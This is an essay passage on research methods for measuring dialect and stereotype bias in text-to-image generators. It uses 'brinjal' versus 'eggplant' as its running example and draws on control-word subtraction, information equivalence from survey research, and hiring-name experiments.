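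Even with the second pair, the result for any one stereotype depends noticeably on how the researchers word it. Two language models generated paraphrases of each stereotype. The researchers split these into random halves and ranked the stereotypes by strength, once with each half. The rank correlations between the halves averaged only about 0.6 to 0.7.

The same subtraction works for dialect words. In the invented figures in the table of controls, the model loses 30 points on dialect words and 22 on equally rare SAE words, which leaves 8 points that rarity does not explain. A researcher using a single pair would attribute all 30 points to dialect, including whatever the model loses on any rare word.

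This works only if the dialect and control words differ in nothing but dialect, which is hard to arrange. The 8 points could still reflect differences in how well people matched the synonyms, how hard the objects are to draw, or what each word suggests about the people in the scene.

### What a word suggests about people

FLUX.1 produced pictures with darker-skinned people for "brinjal" and more decorated settings for "eggplant", which shows why this last difference matters. If the pattern holds up, the word gave the generator information about the scene beyond the name of the vegetable.

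Survey researchers have the same problem. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people are less willing to support a war against a democracy, and describes an imaginary country as either a democracy or a dictatorship. People who read "democracy" may also picture a richer country or an ally, and may oppose the war for that reason instead. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, called the condition that rules this out information equivalence. It requires that the versions of a question not lead people to different beliefs about anything that matters other than the feature under study.

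Names in hiring experiments raise the same difficulty. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names such as Emily and Greg received about 50% more callbacks than those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal. The résumés were otherwise comparable, so the names caused the difference. But a name can suggest a family's income as well as race, and employers might respond to either. An applicant called Lakisha is disadvantaged in both cases, but researchers have to separate the two to explain the discrimination.

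"Brinjal" is like a name in this respect. An illustrator asked for "a man selling brinjal" could reasonably guess that the request came from India and draw an Indian market. The two prompts have the same truth conditions but carry different information.

This may also matter for words the generator has never learned to draw, since it could associate "brinjal" with India but not with vegetables.

Dialect can have this effect even without a dialect word. *DrawL* (Williams, Fitzmorris and colleagues, 2024) changed only the grammar of its prompts, using constructions from dialects associated with marginalized groups. The changes systematically shifted the skin tone and gender of the people in the pictures. In *DialectGen*, dialect grammar barely changed how well pictures fit the prompt. The two findings are compatible because a score for whether a picture shows food on a table doesn't depend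 on the skin tone or gender of the people sitting there. A study should therefore have raters record skin tone and setting as separate outcomes.

One remedy from survey research is to state the background in both versions. For example, a researcher could compare "a man selling eggplant at a market in Mumbai" with "a man selling brinjal at a market in Mumbai". If the difference in skin tone shrinks, the generator was probably using the word to guess the location. But the longer prompt may also help the generator work out what a brinjal is, so the drop in score will no longer be comparable with the original one.

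A generator might draw plainer settings for any word it doesn't recognize. Comparing "brinjal" with a made-up word such as "florp" would test this. If both produce bare stalls, the word's association with India isn't causing the plainness.

Adding a prompt that states the suspected association openly also helps. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) studies stereotypes in generated pictures using sets of three prompts. One is neutral, one expresses the stereotype, and one expresses its opposite. The instructions for writing them forbid unrelated differences in setting, status, objects or mood. A version for dialect words could include "a man selling eggplant", "a man selling brinjal" and "an Indian man selling eggplant". Raters who don't know which prompt produced each picture would record the man's apparent skin tone and how expensive the shop looks.

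If the pictures for "brinjal" and "an Indian man" both show plainer shops than the pictures for the neutral prompt, the generator probably links plain shops with India, and the dialect word triggers that link. Training the model on what a brinjal is wouldn't necessarily remove it. If only "brinjal" produces plainer shops, the cause is more likely a property of the word itself, such as its rarity.

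Williams and colleagues leave open whether a shift in skin tone is a fault. Someone in Chennai who asks for a picture of a man selling "brinjal" may be pleased to get a man who looks Indian, since generators often draw lighter-skinned people by default. They have less reason to be pleased if the shop is also shabbier than the one an American gets for "eggplant".
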